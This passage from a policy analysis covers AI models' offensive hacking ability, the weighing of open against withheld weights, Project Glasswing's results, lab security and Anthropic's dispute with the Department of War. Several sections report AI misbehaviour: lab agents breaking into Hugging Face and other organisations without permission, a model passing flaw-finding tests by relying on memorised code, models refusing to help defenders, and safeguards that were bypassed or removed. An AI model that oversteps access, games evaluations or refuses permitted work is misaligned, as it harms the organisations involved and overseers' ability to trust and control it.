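Anthropic's other results also point to a real advance. On a second, internal benchmark of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for 4 per cent, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 built none. Working with human researchers, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned two publicly known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours. This cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention. Exploits this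 cheap make it riskier than before to delay installing a security update.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its findings need outside support, and they have some. CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the best open-weight model at hacking, and its parent agency estimated the lag behind leading US systems at about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry puts the same model six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Four months before the end of August is late April, just after Mythos Preview appeared, while Barry's estimate goes back to February or earlier. The two estimates therefore disagree about whether GLM-5.3 has reached Mythos Preview's level.

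The security company Irregular tests models on longer attack scenarios modelled on real incidents. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 often got through the first stages of these scenarios but never completed one. In August Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to complete one, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. By October GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. In separate tests with slightly different scenarios, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 12 of 12.

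Irregular also found that some scores may overstate how well models find unknown flaws. It hid flaws in widely used open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model's memory of the original code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model can detect a planted flaw by comparing the code with the original it memorised, but an attacker looking for an unknown flaw has no clean copy to compare. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it inflates the scores of both open and closed models.

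GLM-5.3 may therefore have matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. The evidence of a match is weaker for complete attacks on a network, where K3 succeeded in one attempt out of ten and the newer Mythos Preview in six.

### Finding flaws cheaply

The gap between open-weight and closed models is smallest when a model only has to find flaws. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities.

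In November the Israeli company A Security tested two open-weight and five closed models on web applications it had built for the purpose, so no model could have seen them in training. Each application contained 14 planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of them in every run, and GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent, level with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best closed model in the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* puts the cost per confirmed flaw at $0.81 for DeepSeek, $10.49 for GLM-5.3 and $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models. These figures exclude part of the work, and the test included no Anthropic models.

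Even very small models can recognise a flaw if someone shows them the right piece of code. In April the security company AISLE gave eight models a function containing a serious flaw that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. All eight spotted it, including an open-weight OpenAI model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. On another of Anthropic's examples, results varied widely, and one open-weight model classified the faulty code as safe. Searching a whole operating system for the right function is much harder, so AISLE's test is little evidence of whether these models could have found the flaw unaided.

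The results extend beyond laboratories. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models last summer to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. However, Tenzai's staff are professionals with their own tools, and an amateur with the same models would do worse.

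Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that the risk comes from the whole system of model, tools and permission to act. Booz Allen is a defence contractor with an interest in the spending it recommends, but A Security's results are consistent with its view. A Security ran each model inside a system of four agents that it had designed, and that system may have helped the cheaper models more than the expensive ones.

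The models still differ in how well they carry out longer attacks. The testing company Vals built two simulated corporate networks, the harder of which required a model to break into one company and use it to reach another. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met about 81 per cent of all objectives and a DeepSeek model met 73 per cent. On the harder network, they scored 27 and 21 out of 31, respectively. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reported that a DeepSeek run cost $2 to $3 and an OpenAI run $17 to $46. An attacker could therefore run the DeepSeek model at least five times for the price of one OpenAI run.

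### A network without a planted route

The Last Ones simulation includes a deliberate route for the attacker to find. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder simulation, Zero Energy, which models a research company with stronger security and no deliberate way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models took control of the research network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had led on The Last Ones five months earlier, failed every time.

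GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 to complete the attack, and GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Security software was running, but no person or AI system responded to its alerts. AISI had switched off some Windows protections that did not work in its set-up, and an error in its router made the attack easier than intended. Peter Haigh of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

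AISI tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy. Open-weight models would probably fail there for now, judging by their results on easier networks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one could match it between January and April 2027. It could take longer if the new American limits on renting chips abroad slow Chinese labs.

So far, closed American models have been the first to finish each of AISI's published simulations. This supports the concentration argument's claim that new capabilities appear first at the frontier. Each result is therefore also a few months' warning of what anyone may later be able to download.

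### Safeguards after release

AISI, CAISI and others test closed models with their safeguards switched off. The scores therefore show what the lab, its government and trusted customers can do with a model. A criminal with an ordinary account gets a model that refuses many requests.

The open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". For someone the closed labs would turn away, the best open-weight model may be the best hacking model available, even if it is seven months behind the frontier.

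Other testers found much the same. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 had some safeguards, but that simple techniques which failed against Claude got past them in 64 to 100 per cent of cases.

Better refusals would give only limited protection. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially harder to manipulate through prompts than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that this does not stop people who run the model themselves. Anthropic found that a modified GLM-5.3 with weaker refusals kept most of its ordinary abilities.

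Closed models are within criminals' reach too. By October 2025, AISI had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested. But for some kinds of request, getting past one model's safeguards took experts 40 times as much work as getting past those of a model released six months earlier.

### Criminals, small states and great powers

Criminals can make good use of an unreliable model because they can choose their victims. Suppose a model can take over one in ten weakly defended networks at $100 an attempt. A gang that tries 100 of them would spend $10,000 and expect to take over ten, and it would hardly care which ten. The Last Ones starts with the attacker already inside the network, so the gang would still need a way in, but many criminals already know how to steal or buy a password. They often lack the skill to get from one computer to the rest of the network, and K3 and GLM-5.3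 have begun to supply that skill.

Small states gain in a similar way. A government with a few trained hackers could use an open-weight model for work that now takes people years to learn. It would be more selective than a criminal gang, because it might want one particular ministry's files. A one-in-ten chance of success is less useful against a single target, particularly if a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

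A decisive attack would demand far more, because it would have to hit many networks at once. If a great power had a 90 per cent chance of disabling each of 20 electricity companies, and the chances were independent, it would disable all 20 only about 12 per cent of the time. In published tests, models attack one network at a time and no defenders respond. None of the tests measures whether the damage would last long enough to affect a war.

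Booz Allen Hamilton cites reports that by mid-August suspected Chinese hackers had used autonomous AI against several government bodies in another Asian country. If the hackers worked for Beijing, they did not need public weights. For the United States and China, the main effect of an open-weight model as good as GPT-6 Astra would be many more attackers, including some whom neither government could identify or deter.

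## Whether withholding a model helps defenders or attackers

A lab with a model that is good at hacking can keep it private, give selected defenders access or publish the weights. Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and many other companies argued for broad access in the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 24 July 2026). They wrote that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and rehearse attacks, and that many teams will find and fix more flaws than a few can. The signatories accepted that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but they also saw a risk in relying on a few closed models, because attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders don't notice.

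Amodei agreed with much of the letter but not with this claim. In his statement for Anthropic three days later, he wrote that it seemed "at least as likely" that broad access would help attackers more. He gave the example of biology, where he worried that attacks could be quick to prepare and defences could take years.

### Viruses and software

A new virus is much harder to stop than a software flaw, which millions of computers can fix within days once a programmer has written a patch. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Even in the best case, he expects defence to take several years, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Regulators authorised the first vaccine within a year of the outbreak, but companies then had to manufacture billions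 of doses and health workers had to inject them.

Giving every hospital a powerful model would do little to speed up those last steps, so the letter's argument is weaker for biology than for software. But Amodei describes a worry about future models and offers no evidence that a current model could guide an untrained person through the laboratory work.

*Moonshot's Red Queen* suggests controlling access to the materials, because users may be able to remove the biological safeguards from an open-weight model. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a proposal for such controls in June. The controls would work whichever model an attacker used, including one a Chinese lab published.

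In software, AI has already helped defenders get ahead of attackers. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that searches for flaws, found a critical flaw in the SQLite database program that only attackers had known about, and the developers fixed it before anyone exploited it (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). But Google has experts and its own frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, think well-resourced defenders may gain from AI while organisations with old systems and small budgets fall further behind.

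### Who has to wait

Withholding a model delays only people who can't get a comparable one some other way. An intelligence service might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through a reseller or use a foreign model. A small hospital usually can't do any of these things. If the service finds a substitute before the hospital does, withholding the model delays the hospital longer.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this mathematically. In the model, states and other capable adversaries obtain a substitute at a rate λS, and ordinary defenders at a rate λD. A rate of λ per year means an average wait of 1/λ years. In Commey's starting example, λS is 0.95 and λD is 0.70, so adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43.

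Commey then adds up each group's expected years of access, giving less weight to later years. If ρ is the discount rate, a group's total is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)). This total grows with λ, so withholding gives adversaries more access time than defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD. With his discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90, a difference of about two months.

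That is not enough to justify publishing the model, because publication also helps opportunistic attackers, who would misuse a free download but would never steal or build a model. Commey measures what publication adds for each group by the chance that the group would otherwise still lack a substitute after t years, which is e^(−λt). After one year, this chance is 39 per cent for capable adversaries, 50 per cent for defenders and nearly 100 per cent for opportunists. If the model is equally useful to all three groups, publishing it helps defenders more than capable adversaries, but it helps opportunists most.

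Publication is also irreversible, and the model may be much more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, the model is five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders. Adversaries therefore gain more from its publication, even though they would have found a substitute sooner than defenders would.

An American lab gains no security against China by withholding a model no better than China's best, though it may still keep the model from criminals. If the model has a capability that China lacks, withholding it can delay China in acquiring that capability, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders do with the time.

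### The chance that defenders finish first

A defender-first window gives selected defenders the model some time before the public gets it. To benefit fully, they have to put protection in place before an adversary finds a substitute and before the window closes. Commey gives the probability of this as

μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection and τ is the length of the window in years. The first part is the chance that a defender would beat the adversary if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before it does close.

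AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in hacking. If adversaries need the midpoint, 5.5 months, on average to find a substitute, λS is 12/5.5, or about 2.18. Commey's starting value for μ is 2.5, so defenders take 4.8 months on average. With a six-month window (τ = 0.5), the first part is 0.534 and the second is 0.904, so the defender succeeds about 48 per cent of the time. The adversary finishes first about 42 per cent of the time, and in the remaining 10 per cent the window closes before either has finished.

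These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how much depends on the defenders' speed:

| Average time to deploy protection | 3-month window | 6-month window | 12-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 82% | 85% | 85% |
| 4.8 months | 37% | 48% | 53% |
| 12 months | 17% | 25% | 30% |
| 24 months | 9% | 14% | 17% |

For defenders who take 4.8 months, doubling the window from six months to twelve adds only about five percentage points, while cutting their time to one month adds 37. The last row is closer to Amodei's biology example, where even a year's head start would usually be too short. Against a biological threat, a lab would have to withhold the model for much longer, and that would work only if nobody else published an equivalent.

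The formula assumes that the adversary is equally likely to find a substitute in any week in which it doesn't yet have one. That may be reasonable for theft, which could succeed on the first day, but a rival lab needs time to train a model. If the substitute always arrived after exactly 5.5 months, the 48 per cent would rise to 68 per cent. AISI's lag also gives only a rough estimate of λS, because it is based on the release dates of models and not on how long any particular state needs to get one.

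A 48 per cent success rate would help more against a decisive attack than against crime. If about half of a country's electricity companies strengthened their systems in time, a state that wanted to black out the whole country would need another way into those companies, while a criminal gang could attack a company that hadn't strengthened its systems.

### Four ways to release a model

Commey compares four policies by weighing their benefits, such as privacy and competition, against the expected harm. He tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, and each policy came out best in some of them:

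| Policy | Conditions that favour it | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access through the developer | Severe misuse, and adversaries slow to find a substitute | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights with safeguards | Fairly high misuse, but large benefits from eventual broad access | 31.3% |
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | Moderate misuse | 43.6% |
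| Immediate open weights with minimal restrictions | Very little misuse | 6.8% |

Safeguards help in the model because they deter some opportunists, even though capable users can remove them. But they also hinder legitimate work.

Commey chose his inputs for illustration and did not estimate them from data, so the shares are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 32.3 per cent of combinations when he widened the input ranges and in 7.7 per cent when he narrowed them. In his starting example, a defender-first window of 1.72 years narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he set.

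He lists several quantities that nobody has measured, including how long capable attackers need to find a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. Anthropic's Project Glasswing provides some evidence on both.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

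Eight of the 11 partners later signed the industry letter. Companies can evidently support open weights in general and still accept a head start with a particular model.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

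Anthropic predicted in its announcement that day, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that many other developers would have models of this class within six to 12 months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 about three months later. If it matches Mythos Preview at writing exploits, as Anthropic's tests suggest, defenders had a head start of less than five months on that task.

### What defenders fixed

Large companies that repair their own software used the time well. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). It had found less than a tenth as many with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. By late October, Google had patched 62 flaws that Anthropic reported in Chrome, according to Kumari in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*. Both companies employ security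 teams and can send updates to users automatically.

The total numbers of flaws and patches are less encouraging. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that Glasswing partners confirmed at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) put the number of patches at just over 9,300, or one for every 14 or 15 flaws. But one patch can repair several flaws, and the partners' figures come from only 33 organisations. Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times as high.

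Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, fared worst. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 flaws it considered serious, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. It was early to judge the maintainers, since developers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But some had already asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in early September, just after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 of its 26,153 open-source findings as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Maintainers had therefore fixed between 0.8 and 1.6 per cent of the findings by the time attackers could download a comparable model. Fixing 1.6 per cent in five months corresponds to a μ of about 0.04 in Commey's formula, far below the 2.5 he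 assumed.

That comparison is harsh, because Anthropic kept finding flaws all summer and had told maintainers about only a tenth of them. Some of the findings were also false or trivial. But μ would still be below 0.1 if only half the findings deserved a fix.

The backlog then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that the ledger gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes over the next two months. VulnCheck sells information about software vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its count of fixes comes from the ledger and is probably too low, because VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger listed as fixed.

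The ledger also marked 1,670 findings as duplicates, up from two in September. If other researchers had found the same flaws independently, attackers could find them too. Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean maintainers fixed the important flaws in time.

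Checking reports takes up much of the maintainers' time. Where both ratings were available, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of the findings as high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that highly. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

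Anthropic acknowledged in October that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It then introduced a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, which moves more of the work to them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a $35 million fund for open-source security that the company had already set up. Funding people who can check and repair code may now help defenders more than a better model would.

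Outsiders can't verify most of the results. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without seeing the details. Details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, so Anthropic has a reason to keep them secret, but the secrecy also makes it hard to judge how much a head start helps defenders. Anthropic also earns money from restricted access, since partners pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the free credits run out.

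One result supports the letter's case for broad access. In May Anthropic gave its business customers a scanning tool that used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7, and within three weeks they had patched more than 2,100 flaws. This is more than the open-source ledger showed after seven months. The customers were repairing their own code, which is easier than asking a volunteer to do it, but they did not need the most capable model.

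### Who was left out

About 200 organisations had access after the June expansion, but Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. *Moonshot's Red Queen* asks whether an access programme that might work for 100 companies could work for 10,000.

People outside Glasswing still benefit when Google fixes Chrome, if they install the update. A hospital that runs its own old software gets no such help with it, because no Glasswing partner is responsible for that code. Even in open-source projects, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the fix reaches the project's code, which may be long before every user installs it.

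In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger programme with three levels of access. Security teams, infrastructure operators and open-source maintainers can apply for the first level, which covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software. Organisations can apply for the second level, which also allows authorised test attacks. The third is for a small group, vetted by Anthropic and the US government together, that tests systems such as power grids.

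The US government therefore has a say in which foreign defenders face the fewest restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this leaves allied countries exposed, because their attackers may use frontier AI while their defenders need another government's permission to use it. On 12 June, ten days after Anthropic expanded Glasswing abroad, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use the company's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Fable returned to users abroad on 1 July, but the Commerce Department initially reopened Mythos only to approved American institutions and certain trusted partners.

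Even defenders who have access to a model can find that it refuses to help. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own computers, examining more than 17,000 recorded actions without sending the evidence to an outside company. Commey points out that this is one case and does not show that publishing more models would have prevented the break-in.

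Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one form of insurance for allied countries, alongside negotiated guarantees of access. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing future models. But an older model may be enough for much of the defensive work, because the AI-assisted attacks seen so far have mostly relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

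## Whether a closed lab can keep a decisive capability, and who controls it

Anthropic could give selected defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview only because nobody else had its weights. The concentration argument similarly holds only if a capability developed in an American lab is available to the United States and not to its rivals. But a foreign intelligence service could steal the model, and the company that built it could refuse to let the US government use it freely.

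### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a model avoids the cost of training it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in a report on protecting model weights. To use stolen weights, a thief needs chips to run the model and has to know its architecture, which the files may reveal. The thief can also remove the model's refusals, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

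When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, criminals could download them, but so could hospitals and security companies. If a spy steals a model instead, only the spy's government gets it. Defenders elsewhere can't use it to find flaws in their own systems, and they don't know that they need to fix them quickly. The lab may not notice the theft either, and Washington would then go on planning around a lead that no longer exists.

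Theft can also shorten a lead well below the estimates based on release dates. If a rival copies a model two months after a lab finishes it, the lead lasts two months, even if the rival would have needed seven to build its own. A military that takes three months to put the model to use would then start using it after the rival already had a copy.

A longer lead gives thieves more time to steal a model. If a foreign service had a 5 per cent chance of stealing a particular model in any month, the lab would have a 70 per cent chance of keeping it for seven months, but only a 29 per cent chance for 24 months, the longest lead Anthropic hopes for. The lab would have newer models by then, so the thief would have to succeed repeatedly to keep up. Even so, chip controls that lengthen the American lead are less useful if the labs can't protect what they build.

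RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The examples were a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Those leaks became public, but a state that stole a model would try to keep the theft secret, so the absence of a known case is weak evidence that no state has stolen one.

### How well the labs protect their models

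In a talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described the five security levels that RAND's report defined by the attackers a lab could probably stop. A lab at level 1 can keep out amateurs, and one at level 3 can also resist organised cybercriminals and dishonest employees. Level 5 is for a lab that a state has made a priority target. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards level 5, guessed that most frontier labs were between levels 2 and 3.

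A more recent estimate is hardly better. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. The Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Newsit adds that Anthropic acknowledged needing to invest more against advanced state threats, while OpenAI pointed to its many layers of protection. Neither estimate comes from a published audit, but if they are roughly right, a determined intelligence service could probably get into both companies.

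The best-known warning that closed labs could lose their secrets came from Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that American labs would leak the key ideas behind human-level AI to China within 12 to 24 months. He was less worried about the weights of GPT-4, which he thought would be of little use without the methods behind them. He most feared the theft of a model that could automate AI research, because China could immediately use it to build better models.

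Aschenbrenner also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that Chinese spies had fully penetrated the labs and were downloading everything each night, but later evidence suggests otherwise. If Andreessen were right, keeping weights closed would deny them to everyone except Beijing. Chinese models still trail by months, and *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that in September 2026 American security agencies were warning about distillation. A Chinese lab with Claude's weights would have had little reason to collect millions of its answers through fake accounts. Chinese intelligence may still have stolen models without sharing them with commercial labs.

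Methods are harder to protect than weights because an engineer can explain a new training method in a short conversation. The weights of frontier models take up terabytes, which RAND thinks makes theft easier to detect and prevent. If a lab limited the data leaving its network to 100 megabits a second, copying a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about a day and a half, and at 1 megabit a second it would take nearly five months.

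In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) list 44 ways such knowledge could get out, including a glimpse of someone's screen. They recommend dividing a project so that few people know all of it. They think a lab might also have to restrict remote work, travel and communication to guard against the most capable states.

OpenAI has trained its staff to expect spies, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. In one training scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work. In October 2026 federal authorities charged an OpenAI employee with trying to record conversations using a device behind a conference-room television. They did not charge him with stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign state, and his lawyer called the allegations out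 of character.

### The price of better protection

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), drafted with frontier labs and government partners, is meant to keep security level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Work has to begin now because secure buildings and hardware take years to plan. OpenAI wants to have a full AI researcher by March 2028, so the model Aschenbrenner was most worried about could exist before any lab can protect it from a determined state.

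Thiergart described several practical obstacles. Many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens, government security clearances take too long, and engineers don't want to move to a guarded site in the desert. It is also unclear whether a lab at level 5 could let customers use its models. If it couldn't, only the lab and perhaps the government could use the best-protected model.

Security can also slow research. A 10 per cent slowdown, the example Aschenbrenner gave, would set a lab back about 1.2 months a year, which is 17 to 30 per cent of a lead of four to seven months. He argued that the United States would still be better off keeping 90 per cent of its speed than losing everything to theft, but an individual lab has to worry about American competitors that don't take the same precautions.

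*AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly argues that the company pays for the extra protection while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. It also argues that only the government has the powers needed for level 5 security. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after a private lab's crash security programme, China could probably steal the weights if it made that its top priority.

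If states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue, very good security could make rivals more nervous. A lab at security level 5 would block the quieter methods of sabotage, and a rival might then have to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing. Thiergart argues that the possibility of sabotage is a reason to protect the labs, because if an attack disrupts the leader's work just as AI research becomes automated, the leader may never catch up.

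### Break-ins by the labs' own models

A lab can also lose control of a model without losing its weights, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

No comparable open-weight model was available at the time of the Hugging Face break-in. Even Kimi K3, published later in July, was far behind the best American models at hacking. Models from closed labs therefore caused serious incidents before anyone could download a model that strong. The labs kept outsiders from using these models by keeping the weights private, but the models still got into other people's computers.

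These incidents don't show that closed models are more dangerous than open ones. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the agents on computers they controlled, so they could shut the agents down and investigate. A criminal using an open-weight model would break in on purpose and not publish a report about it.

But they do weaken the assumption that a closed model is contained. Thiergart argues that labs should treat their models as possible insider threats, because a capable agent may try to copy itself out or take over computers. Breaking into another company is a different task from smuggling out several terabytes of weights, but if an agent can get out of a test, the lab can't be sure its own secrets are safe from it.

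### Anthropic and the Department of War

Even if a lab keeps its model from everyone else, the US government does not automatically control it. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War was the first major test of this. TechSpot reports that the US military had used Claude in the January 2026 raid in Venezuela and in the war with Iran. But Anthropic's contracts ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

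In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for the limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. He thought such weapons might one day be critical for defence, but that current models were too unreliable for them. He objected to the surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. In his view, this was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI, so a promise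 to obey the law would not prevent it.

The department threatened to remove Claude from its systems and to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Amodei said it had never given an American company. It also threatened to force Anthropic to drop the limits by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the label implied that Claude was a danger and using the Act implied that it was essential.

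The government chose to exclude Anthropic. President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, according to MeriTalk. On 3 March Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws, and his department later ordered its products removed within 180 days. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first action against Anthropic.

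Anthropic challenged both designations and has so far won one case and lost the other. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the department had acted unlawfully. She wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation two to one.

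Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns tampering by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The appeals court therefore needed to find only that the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit the department's use of it, not that Anthropic meant any harm. The dissenting judge thought the law in the Washington case also required malicious intent.

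According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had called a potential military operation a violation of its terms. The second point is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim in February that the company had never objected to particular operations. However, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery.

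Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018.

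The appeals ruling lets the Department of War stop buying Claude but does not entitle the department to use Claude on its own terms. The department could do without Anthropic because OpenAI was willing to sell it a similar model. If Anthropic alone had held a decisive capability, excluding the company would have left the American military without that capability.

Lin noted that the department kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation. In June 2026, Anthropic reportedly had engineers at the National Security Agency, which is part of the department. The government seems willing to overlook a dispute when it wants a capability badly enough.

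Other labs now have a reason to be more accommodating to the government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the same law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operations.

### The June directive

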